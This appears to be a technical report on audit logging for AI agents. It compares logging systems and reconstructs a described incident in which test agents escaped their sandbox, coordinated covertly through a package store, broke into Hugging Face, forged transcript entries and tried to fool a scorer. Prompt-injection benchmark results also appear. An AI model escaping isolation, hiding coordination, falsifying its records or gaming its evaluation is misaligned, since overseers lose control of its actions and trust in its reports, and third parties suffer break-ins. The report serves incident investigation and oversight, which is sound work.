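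In a worse case, the action changes the Executor itself, which then reports false results. The intentions and commits remain trustworthy, so an investigator can compare them with the outside systems. For example, if the Executor reports that the refund failed but the payment service shows that it was paid, one of the two records is wrong.

The worst case is an action that changes the Voters or the Decider, because no later approval can then be trusted. LogAct is designed to prevent this by running these components on separate infrastructure under different credentials. An intruder who controls only the Executor then can't forge a vote or a commit, as they could forge an approval by taking over an ordinary harness.

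The tested systems had less separation than the design calls for. The Meta team built three versions, but only LogClaw, which they wrote from scratch, can run the Driver and Executor separately. The experiments mainly used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and an in-house harness, with the Driver running alongside the Executor. Harmful code in the Executor might therefore have reached the Driver, the component allowed to write intentions. Under one of LogAct's policies, the Decider commits every intention without waiting for votes, so it would also commit a forged one.

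Agent Flight Recorder sends all events through one writer, which numbers them and can mark which ones ran at the same time. A log with several uncoordinated writers can lose entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested its own audit ledger and found that 9.66 percent of records disappeared without an error with two simultaneous writers, and 31.32 percent with eight. The test also left 12 torn lines, which a program reading the log skips silently unless it is written to count them.

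Such losses make it less safe to conclude from a missing record that an action was never taken, even if nothing has crashed and nobody has tampered with the log. Eisenach and colleagues avoid them in L3M by letting only one component append to an agent's log. Models, tools and incoming mail send signals to that component. LogAct accepts entries from several components, but its log gives each entry a definite position.

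### How LogAct restarts

Which failures the log survives depends on where LogAct stores it. The team built one version that keeps the log in memory, where a crash erases it, and another that keeps it in a SQLite database, where it survives a restart but not the loss of the machine. A third version keeps the log in a remote key-value store, so it survives even if the agent's machine is lost.

Each component recovers differently. The Decider's recovery is the simplest, because the same votes always lead to the same decision. If two Deciders run at once, the log contains two identical commits, and the Executor ignores the second.

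Two Drivers would be more dangerous, since each would query the model and propose its own action. A new Driver therefore begins by appending an entry that announces its takeover. In the paper's example, this entry gets position 9 and an intention from the old Driver arrives at position 10, so every component must ignore that intention. An investigator must also know this rule, or they will count entry 10 as an action the agent may have taken.

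LogAct aims for at-most-once execution in the Executor. After a restart, the Executor appends a special result entry that records the restart. The Driver passes this entry to the model, which proposes the exploratory code and repairs described earlier. These proposals go through the Voters like any others, so the log also records the recovery.

At-most-once execution applies to a single intention. If the model checks for the refund before it appears and proposes it again, LogAct treats the second refund as a new intention, so the customer can still be refunded twice. An old Executor may also have only stalled, so Balakrishnan and colleagues say that the new one must cut it off from outside services, or the agent must use requests that are safe to repeat.

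Agent Flight Recorder is a recorder that runs alongside an existing agent. It has no comparable procedure, so the agent needs some other way to restart.

### A recovery run with 2,000 folders

The Meta team demonstrated recovery on one task, in which a worker agent had to calculate a checksum (a short value for detecting changes) for each of 2,000 folders in a large codebase. The task usually took one or two minutes, and the researchers repeated it until the eighth run exceeded a three-minute limit. The worker had finished 1,184 folders when it was killed.

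They then started a second agent and told it to recover from a crash. They instructed it to read only the intentions in the old log, redo the last one without repeating work if possible, and fix any obvious cause of slowness.

The second agent counted 1,184 lines in the worker's output file, then listed the 816 remaining folders. It worked out from the old code that the worker had been listing and sorting every file in each folder, which was slow on a network drive, and it tested a faster method. These steps took 31 seconds. The agent then finished the 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

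The 290-fold speedup reported in the paper came from better code, not from the log. The log preserved the program that the worker had been running. The agent learned from the output file how far the program had got, because the log has no result entry for an interrupted intention.

The task was also easy to recover, because calculating a checksum twice does no harm and the output file immediately showed the worker's progress. Neither is true of issuing refunds. The prompt told the agent that there had been a crash and hinted that the code was slow. LogAct committed the agent's actions without votes.

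This was one demonstration, so it can't show how often such recoveries succeed. Xu's fault-injection trials tested a much simpler runtime but interrupted it thousands of times.

### What logging costs

Balakrishnan and colleagues measured LogAct's overhead while an agent wrote, compiled and ran a small C program. The task took 30 seconds and produced about 80 kilobytes of log, 70 of which were the system prompt, the fixed instructions the harness gives the model. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model each time, but LogAct logs only what is new. At the rate of the other 10 kilobytes every 30 seconds, an agent running around the clock would add roughly 29 megabytes a day.

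The agent spent most of the 30 seconds waiting for the model. Voting took the next most time, but far less, and the Decider's time was too short to see in the paper's chart. The same was true when the log was stored across several regions.

Checking actions takes much longer than recording them. The team ran an older model on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text planted in emails and documents can hijack an agent. The columns below show the share of attacks that succeeded, the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, and the average time per task.

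| Setup | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| Voter with fixed rules | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| Fixed rules, plus a model that can overrule them | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |

A language model wrote the rules after looking at the same agent's runs, so the rules might stop fewer attacks of a new kind. The attacks that still succeeded involved only a text reply and no action, so they produced no intention for a Voter to block. An investigator who searched only the write-ahead records would miss them too.

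Agent Flight Recorder's developers timed each part of their system separately by adding one layer at a time. They generated 10,000 artificial events and repeated the test 30 times. Only the slowest 1% of events took longer than the 99th-percentile time.

| Version | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Eight-field events | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
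| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

The eight-field events are faster than plain JSON because they use a more efficient binary format. The paper says the full system "adds" about 48 microseconds, but that is the total time. A plain log takes 20 microseconds, so the full system adds about 27. On 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent, it added about 14 microseconds.

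The median also does not reflect the slowest step. After every hundredth event, the recorder closes a batch, builds the Merkle tree and signs a transaction for the blockchain. If this takes 30 milliseconds each time, the average time per event is about a third of a millisecond, seven times the median. That excludes the time to send the transaction, which Bindschaedler and colleagues would do in the background.

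The paper doesn't mention flushing records to disk, which is a more serious omission for crash recovery. The test seems not to have included a flush, since an eight-field event took six microseconds from start to finish, probably too little time for a drive to confirm that it has stored anything. The 48 microseconds are therefore most likely the time it takes to prepare a record, not the time an agent would have to wait before it could safely act.

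*AuditWeave* (2026) describes another tamper-evident log with a similar figure. The log took 22.42 microseconds to record each event in a hash chain, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add an entry to a list in memory. A single processor core could still record about 44,600 events a second. Because the comparison was with a list in memory, we can't tell from this result how much time durable storage adds either.

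Xu's full runtime, which did keep durable records, took about 24 milliseconds per operation on Linux. It spent much of that time on other work, such as sealing evidence, so the figure is a poor estimate of how long a flush takes. But even 24 milliseconds is short compared with a model call that takes several seconds.

Reading a log can take longer than writing it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a search through a ledger of 50,000 lines took 164 milliseconds in one direction and 676 in the other. If a harness searched its whole history for duplicates before every refund, this delay would be far more noticeable than the time added by a hash chain. An index of pending records would avoid most of the search delay.

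### Testing the recorder against tampering

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 events to see which layer would detect it. They tried each attack at ten positions, including the last two events.

| Attack | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
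| Show a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The versions without a hash chain detected nothing, and no version raised a false alarm. The hash chain detected changes at nine out of ten positions (90 percent). It missed the change to the last event because no later event contained that event's fingerprint. The Merkle tree detected this change because the recorder had saved the event's fingerprint when it closed the batch.

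These results depend on what the simulated intruder did. The hash chain could reach 90 percent only if the intruder didn't recompute the later links, and a plain hash chain can't stop an intruder from doing that. The Merkle trees are open to the same attack if the intruder can also rewrite the saved fingerprints.

The test also doesn't cover pending records, because its 10,000 events divide evenly into batches of 100 and the last event was already in a finished tree. An agent is far more likely to crash in the middle of a batch. If it crashed after event 9,950, the last 50 events would have no tree, and a change to the final one would go unnoticed again. The researchers say that an investigator needs a copy on another machine to detect that an intruder has cut off the end of the log.

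### What anchoring costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues deployed the recorder's anchoring program on a public test network and sent 100 transactions to measure how much computation each used. They then estimated fees for Ethereum and for a layer-2 network, a cheaper system that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The costs below are for 100,000 events, and the exposed period is calculated at one event a second.

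| Events per anchor | Exposed period | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 minutes | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar amounts assume fixed fees and a price of $2,500 per ether, but both change constantly. The gap between the two networks is so large that it would probably remain after most such changes.

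The exposed period is longer for a quiet agent. If the shop's agent produces three events an hour, a batch of 100 takes more than 33 hours to fill, and a record could go unanchored for that long. The shop could shorten the period by also closing a batch every few minutes, whether or not it is full.

It could even anchor every event separately for about a fifth of a cent each at the paper's layer-2 prices, which is trivial beside a 400-dollar refund. But to protect the write-ahead record from a later takeover, the harness would have to wait for the network to accept the anchor before sending the request. The recorder doesn't do this. When the blockchain is unavailable, the agent carries on without anchors, and the exposed period grows. An operator who wants more time to alter the log can also delay an anchor, so someone outside the organisation has to check that anchors arrive regularly.

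### Searching the log after a failure

A good log should also help an investigator find the relevant entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in three artificial scenarios and searched the logs for them. They measured precision, the share of search results that were relevant.

In the first scenario, an agent reads a document with a hidden malicious instruction and later runs a destructive command. The researchers searched for the safety rule that had checked that command. A keyword search of the plain log returned 79 lines, of which one was relevant (a precision of 0.013). A search of the eight-field events for the exact rule returned only the correct event. The researchers also checked whether a different agent had delegated the command. The keyword search returned all 13 delegations in the log, while the structured search followed a link to the correct one. The plain log had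 no such links, so the researchers couldn't use it to trace the full path from the document to the command.

In the second scenario, an agent confused a test system with a live one. The keyword search found two entries, and the structured search found the one that mattered. The third scenario was a dispute between two organisations. Every version of the log contained enough information to settle it, but only the anchored version let an outsider check the answer without trusting either side.

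The keyword search is a weak baseline. It looked for "policy_eval" or "guardrail" anywhere in the log, while the structured search looked for a particular rule by name. An experienced investigator would narrow the keyword search after seeing 79 results. The researchers acknowledge that they compared their system with plain JSON logging rather than a mature audit product, and that part of the improvement comes from the search tool.

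The eight-field events had perfect precision in the first scenario without a hash chain or anchors. An organisation that mainly wants faster investigations could therefore start by logging better fields and add the cryptography later.

In LogAct's tests, the logs were read by other agents. Besides the recovery run, the Meta team had six agents add type annotations to a large Python codebase while a supervisor agent read their logs and sent them advice. The group finished 17 percent more files than a group without a supervisor and used 41 percent fewer tokens. This shows that an agent can get useful information from such a log during the work, but the supervisor didn't have to work out what had happened after a failure or convince anyone who doubted the log.

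Both papers thus support the view that logging every action adds little to an agent's running time, because the model takes far longer to choose an action than the harness takes to record it. Neither paper tested whether the log helps someone who did not build it. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote the queries themselves and planted the failures they were looking for. They list the lack of independent incident responders and real incidents among their study's weaknesses.

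Related work has the same gap. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* tested its audit records on runs with deliberately injected faults, and says that live systems still need broader evaluation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a prototype and calls for studies of how developers, auditors and regulators use such records, and for field experiments on whether an audit trail changes anyone's behaviour.

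## What investigators could reconstruct from logs in real incidents

Bindschaedler and colleagues searched their logs for failures they had planted themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators of this real incident had a harder task, and nobody had designed the surviving records for an investigation.

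The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the internal store from which they downloaded software packages. They also used Artifactory to reach the internet, and from there entered Hugging Face's systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), AI risk researchers at METR and Redwood Research, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

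The case shows which gaps investigators run into, and for each gap we can ask whether write-ahead records would have closed it. We can't judge from it how well such records work in practice, because the published accounts don't suggest that OpenAI's harness flushed a record before each action.

### Who held which records

The evidence was spread over several organisations:

| Record | Where it was | What it contained |
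|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | OpenAI | Each agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs |
| Message board | OpenAI's Artifactory | About 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had sent one another |
| Agents' working logs | An outside sandbox, rented by another company's customer, that the agents had taken over | Commands the agents had issued from there |
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | Activity on its data-processing machines and its public interface |
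| Staged files | A user's account at an outside storage service | Credentials and other material that the agents had put there |

Hugging Face published first, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company reported that it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it did not know which model the agents used. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of a later, fuller timeline that covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

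Most of that timeline came from the attacking agents' own logs, some of which Hugging Face retrieved from the outside sandbox while it was stopping the intrusion. It matched these to individual commands and compared them with its own platform logs. Retrieving them was partly luck, because if the agents had deleted the logs or someone had shut down the sandbox first, Hugging Face would have had only its own logs.

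Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed attempts, and that reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand was impractical. Hugging Face first tried to have commercial AI models read the logs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

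Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did to its systems, but it could only infer that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Reasoning text is weak evidence on its own, but the messages support it here because agents assigned each other tasks toward that goal and carried them out.

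### Four days between the disclosure and the link to OpenAI

OpenAI did not know on 16 July that its own agents were the intruders. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives this sequence:

- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity connected with Artifactory. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run but see no connection with Hugging Face.
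- 20 July: Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the files in the outside storage account and report them to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. Willison's favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been.

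Hugging Face had reconstructed a timeline of the attack by 16 July, but the timeline did not show whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face and OpenAI worked that out by comparing three identifiers. Neither could have done so alone, because Hugging Face had the server name but didn't know what had been running behind it, and OpenAI had the credentials but didn't know that anyone had misused them.

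Write-ahead records would probably not have shortened the four days, because the evidence already existed. When OpenAI later collected transcripts for the outside investigators, its searches included one for Hugging Face's web addresses. Running that search on 16 July might have revealed the link at once, but it would also have returned harmless mentions, and someone would first have had to suspect OpenAI's own agents. If the log had recorded the recipient of each request in a separate field, the search would have been quick enough to run routinely whenever a company the agents can reach reports a break-in.

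### An earlier break-in that left less evidence

OpenAI's own systems had been compromised earlier. According to its technical report, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June. An alert the next day led staff to the run, where they noticed agents using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories, add-ons that could run commands, and changed settings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists signals of this kind among those OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

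On 5 July, the responders found the effects of the agents' actions in Artifactory itself. These proved that someone had taken control of it, but they were much weaker evidence of which agent had done it, because many of the test environments logged in with the same credential. Write-ahead records would have helped if each had named the agent and its run. Tracing a request from Artifactory back to an agent would also have required the harness to send a run number with each request and Artifactory to log it.

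It isn't clear how much of this earlier evidence survives. OpenAI says it took the compromised Artifactory offline and preserved its storage. Wijk and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, the switch to a fresh Artifactory on 6 July erased all the messages on the old board. Both statements can be true if the preserved storage still holds copies of the messages. But the outside investigators saw no messages from that period and only one transcript, so they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps.

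### How the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

On their first two visits, the investigators had only up to about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and checked whether the agent that wrote each one was in the set. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and only three of these came from an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and could trace a quarter of them to agents in the set. The investigators had been reading less than a third of the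 relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for references to the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages, with these results:

- For 93 messages, they found the exact tool call that had written the message.
- For six more, they found the agent but not the call. (The report's breakdown of these six adds up to seven, so it probably counts one message twice.)
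- For one message, they found no agent.

From this they conclude that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 percent of it. A sample of 100 is fairly small for such claims. By the usual statistical standard, one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 percent, and 93 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 86 to 97 percent.

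The method is still a good one, and it would work for an ordinary agent's log. The board served as a counterparty log because a different system wrote it and each message on it had to come from some agent's action. The shop could do the same by drawing 100 refunds at random from the payment service's records and looking for each in its own log. The test can only detect missing actions that left a trace in the other system's records, so it would not detect an agent that read files and posted nothing.

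The larger set changed the investigators' conclusions as well as their confidence. They had thought the word "PHASEONE" in many messages referred to a stage of a joint project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They also discovered only then that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts.

The two sources also show why nobody should count attempts as completed actions, a mistake just as easy to make with write-ahead records. Wijk and colleagues built a second list of messages by collecting from the transcripts the most important ones that agents had written or read. It had about 110,000 messages, although the board held only about 70,000 messages and files. They think the excess comes mainly from messages that agents tried and failed to post, for instance because they were too long.

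### Actions without times

The transcripts had approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run, but none for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated them. They looked for places where an agent had happened to learn the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spread the steps in between evenly. If step a happened at time tₐ and step b at time t_b, they placed a step i between them at:

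> tᵢ = tₐ + (t_b − tₐ) × (i − a) / (b − a)

Suppose an agent saw the time 10:00 at step 100 and 10:20 at step 140. The formula puts step 110 at 10:05. But if the agent spent 15 of those 20 minutes on step 105, step 110 happened at about 10:16.

The investigators checked the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These tests somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and the tests can't measure errors in long stretches without known times. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The ten times that agents had read from their surroundings were correct to within seconds, and the ten estimated times were correct to within a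 few minutes.

An error of a few minutes in the estimated times doesn't change the overall account of the attack, which lasted days, but it can obscure which of two agents discovered something first when hundreds were working at once. In one case, the estimates put an apparent falsification of a transcript before the message board existed. Wijk and colleagues think this is wrong, but can't tell whether the transcript was out of order, the estimate was far off, or the event was something else.

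A write-ahead record with a time and a record number would have closed this gap, as would any log that stamps each entry, before or after the action. OpenAI could supply 20 exact times, which suggests that the information existed somewhere but nobody had stored it where investigators could use it.

### Activity that resets erased

Some transcripts also lacked parts of the agent's activity. OpenAI's test system sometimes reset an agent's container, the isolated environment where it ran. A reset returned the container and the agent's context to an earlier state and removed the most recent part of the transcript, but it did not undo anything the agent had done outside the container.

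Two of the 100 sampled messages came from such an erased period, both from the same agent. Its later reasoning refers to messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. The same problem arises for the shop whose log ends before a refund that the payment service has already paid. With only the transcript, both an investigator and the agent itself would have concluded that the agent never sent the messages.

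Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. Outsiders can't check this figure because OpenAI considered the method for estimating the length of a reset confidential and had it removed from the report.

Write-ahead records would have helped with resets only if the harness had kept them where the reset would not erase them. A reset would have erased any record inside the container, even one that had been flushed. L3M, the Amazon harness described earlier, keeps such records when an agent is rewound.

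Other transcripts stopped too early. For three sampled messages, the transcript ended between half an hour and about three and a half hours before the message appeared. If the harness crashed and lost its latest entries, flushing each record to disk before the action would have saved them. If someone cut the transcript short when copying it, better logging would not have prevented the loss, but consecutive record numbers and a closing record would have made it easier to notice.

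The message that arrived three and a half hours late came from a background process an agent had started, which posted a message whenever a certain program ran. The investigators found the tool call that started the process, but it did not specify when messages would go out or how many there would be. A write-ahead record of the call would have lacked the same information. The harness could have recorded each message separately only if the background process had also been forced to send its requests through the recorder.

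### Forged entries, borrowed names and a board that agents could reach

Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, with forged entries, in which the recorded tool call or output did not match what happened. All the forgeries they found were small tests that were easy to spot. They acknowledge that they could have missed more skilful forgeries, and their search did miss some cases that they found in other ways. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts.

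Write-ahead records would not by themselves have prevented this. A record made before the call is only as accurate as the harness's information about what is about to run, and in these transcripts that information was wrong. Flushing the record or adding it to a hash chain would have preserved the false entry without correcting it. An investigator can detect such an entry by comparing it with evidence from the system that received the action, or from a recorder that the agent can't reach.

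Agents chose their own names on the board, and any agent could have written under another's name. The investigators were at first unsure whether a name always belonged to the same agent, but became more confident once they could trace messages to transcripts. Some agents also had trouble with impostors, and on 13 July, 19 of them published cryptographic keys and began to sign their messages. The signed messages the report lists add up to 429, a tiny share of the total.

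OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran Artifactory, so they could have changed or deleted messages before the copy was made. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages in the days up to 13 July but never succeed. They think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but can't rule it out because they had no transcripts from the later period. Write-ahead records of the agents' actions would have helped only if they covered that week and were out of the agents' reach. A daily copy of the board on another system, or an anchored fingerprint of it, would have shown more directly whether the board had been altered.

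People could read only a fraction of this material. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages. One agent mistakenly left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they could not rule out deliberate deception. Logging in separate fields might have reduced the amount of reading, though logging earlier would not have. If the logs had stored each request's recipient in its own field, a simple program could have listed all requests to Hugging Face without a language model to interpret them.

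### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI decided much of what the outside investigators could examine, including the period, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, and Fortune (2026) described the review as limited to 7 to 13 July. The agreed questions did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, how well OpenAI had investigated it, or whether the agents had behaved similarly on other occasions. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the unreleased model that about 95 percent of the agents ran on. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30.

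Wijk and colleagues disclose these terms and view their access favourably. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report mentions, that its researchers were forthcoming, and that it twice invited them back to fix gaps they had pointed out. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

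The terms matter more for some conclusions than for others. Readers can be fairly confident that hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack, because Hugging Face independently recorded an attack of that size and the investigators checked the transcripts against the board. The claim that nobody removed anything from the transcripts before the investigators received them depends on OpenAI's word and on the fact that the investigators noticed no sign of removal.

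### A procedure for reconstructing events

The methods that worked in this case and the rules from earlier sections suggest a procedure for investigating any incident with an agent.

Investigators should first copy every log to storage that neither the agent nor its operators can alter, compute a fingerprint of each copy, and record who made it and when. They should start with the records that will disappear soonest, such as those on temporary machines, on machines about to be rebuilt, and at outside services that delete old entries. They should do this before restarting the agent, because a restarted agent adds new entries.

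**2. Listing the pending records.** The list should include any action whose outcome the log gives as "unknown". If the organisation has only transcripts, the list should instead contain the tool calls without an output and note where each transcript ends. A list made from transcripts will be incomplete, since a call under way at the crash may not be in the transcript.

**3. Investigators can match the records in both directions.** They can look up every pending record in the counterparty log, by idempotency key if there is one and otherwise by recipient, arguments and time, to settle what happened to the actions they know about. They can then look in the agent's log for each entry in the counterparty log, or for a random sample if there are too many, to find actions that the agent's log lacks. They should also check at least a sample of the outcome records marked successful, because an agent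 may have forged them or the service may have acted twice.

**4. Put the events in order.** Within one log, use the record numbers. Between two logs with different clocks, use actions that appear in both. The service must have acted after the harness wrote the write-ahead record and before it wrote the outcome record. If w and o are the times of those two records on the shop's clock, s is the time of the action on the service's clock, and θ is the amount by which the service's clock is behind, then:

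> w − s ≤ θ ≤ o − s

Suppose the shop wrote its two records for a refund at 10:15:30.100 and 10:15:30.521, and the service logged the payment at 10:15:28.390. The service's clock is then between 1.710 and 2.131 seconds behind the shop's. A second refund might give a range of 1.650 to 2.050 seconds. The lag must fall within both ranges, so it is between 1.710 and 2.050 seconds.

The investigator can now estimate when an action happened even if it has no outcome record. If the service logged a disputed refund at 10:21:10.000, the refund happened between 10:21:11.710 and 10:21:12.050 on the shop's clock. If a manager withdrew the agent's permission at 10:21:15, the payment came first, but if the withdrawal was at 10:21:11.900, the investigator can't tell the order from the logs and should say so. The calculation assumes that both clocks ran at the same speed and neither was adjusted in the meantime,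 so the refunds used for comparison should be close in time to the disputed one.

A log written only after each action gives the latest time the action could have happened, but not the earliest, unless it also stores when the call began. Write-ahead records have the small additional advantage of giving the earliest time.

Each step in a reconstruction should be labelled confirmed if records from both sides of the action agree on it, in doubt if the surviving records don't show whether it happened, or contradicted if two records, or two accounts based on them, can't both be right. Each label should cite its sources, so that readers can see whether "confirmed" depends on records from two organisations or from two systems within one.

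The absence of an action from the counterparty's log shows that it never took effect only if the counterparty logs every action of that kind and the investigator has allowed for requests that arrive late.

### The procedure applied to the Hugging Face intrusion

The investigators had no write-ahead records, so step 2 produces a list of gaps rather than pending actions. The most important gaps are the erased periods, the logs that end early, and a moment at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July when a large share of the agents, including all the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped at once. The table labels six claims about the incident.

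| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production machines | OpenAI's transcripts, and Hugging Face's platform logs | Confirmed |
| The agents lost their access on 13 July | Hugging Face reports cutting it off, and agents noted that their credentials had stopped working | Confirmed |
| Something outside the agents stopped many of them on 12 July | They stopped together, without having discussed it beforehand | In doubt |
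| Agents had not altered the message board when OpenAI copied it | No successful deletion in the transcripts up to 13 July, but administrator access by 19 July | In doubt |
| No test machine ran a software image that agents had swapped in Artifactory | OpenAI found no evidence that one did | In doubt to outsiders |
| The agents mainly wanted the test's solutions | Hugging Face inferred this, and Wijk and colleagues concluded otherwise | Contradicted |

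The first claim is confirmed, but its timing comes from only one side. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the first such command ran at around 16:00 UTC on 11 July. Matching that command to an entry in Hugging Face's platform logs would give a second and probably better time. Matching other commands the same way would also correct the nearby estimates, just as the completed refunds do for the shop.

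Write-ahead records would have shown what each agent was about to do when it stopped on 12 July, and therefore which actions against Hugging Face might have been left half finished. To explain why the agents stopped, an investigator would instead need the log of whatever system started and ended the test runs, and the outside investigators don't report having seen that log.

In July, agents replaced a software image in Artifactory's store with one that they controlled, and any test machine that downloaded it would have run their code. OpenAI's conclusion that no machine downloaded it depends on how complete its records are. If Artifactory logs every download and nobody altered that log, finding no download in it is strong evidence that none took place. But agents later gained control of Artifactory, and OpenAI has not published the log. OpenAI may well have good grounds for its conclusion,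 but an outside reader can't check them, so the label for this claim is different for OpenAI and for outside readers.

Investigators could not settle the disagreement about motive from a log of actions. An agent that wanted the solutions and an agent that wanted to understand the scorer would both have searched Hugging Face for data about the test and copied many of the same files. Investigators could distinguish between them only by reading the transcripts and messages, which were at OpenAI.

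The accounts also differ on smaller details, such as how many Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. OpenAI reports 14 in a public dataset, while Wijk and colleagues report two working ones. Perhaps only two of the 14 worked, or the accounts describe different moments. The number of usable credentials will remain in doubt until someone compares the 14 with Hugging Face's record of which credentials were valid and which the agents used.

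An investigator should also keep the earlier labels when new evidence changes them, for the same reason that a harness should not overwrite a pending record. On 16 July, the model behind the attack was unknown. Four days later, three matching identifiers pointed to OpenAI, and by late August transcripts supported the connection. A reader who sees only the final label can't judge the decisions made in between, such as OpenAI's decision to ask on 17 July whether it was one of the victims.

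## Limits of logs written by the agent's own side

Some transcripts in the Hugging Face case contained tool calls that the agents had faked, and a hash chain would have preserved those entries perfectly. Tamper-evident methods protect an entry only after someone has written it. They don't prevent three other failures, shown here with the 400-dollar refund on order 6120:

- False entry: record 731 gives the amount as 40 dollars, although the request was for 400.
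- Missing entry: the agent runs a script that contacts the payment service directly, so the harness never records the refund.
- Withheld or replaced log: the shop refuses to show its insurer the log, or keeps a tidied version from the start and hands that over.

In each case, every link can be valid in the log the insurer receives. Anchoring stops the shop from replacing a log later, but the shop can still anchor a false one.

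The risk of each failure depends on who writes the log. The table lists six possible writers, ordered roughly from least to most independent of the agent. Attested hardware is a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

| Writer | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, in its messages | Its stated plan and its account of the result | Anything it omits or gets wrong | The model, and anyone whose text reaches its prompt |
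| The harness | Exact tool calls, approvals, refusals and replies | What a script does once it is running | The operator, or an agent or intruder with access to the harness's account |
| A separate process or network gateway | Requests that pass through it, including those it blocks | Purpose, local actions, and traffic that takes another route | Whoever administers the gateway |
| The operating system's kernel | Programs, files and connections on the machine | Authority, purpose, and the contents of encrypted traffic | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
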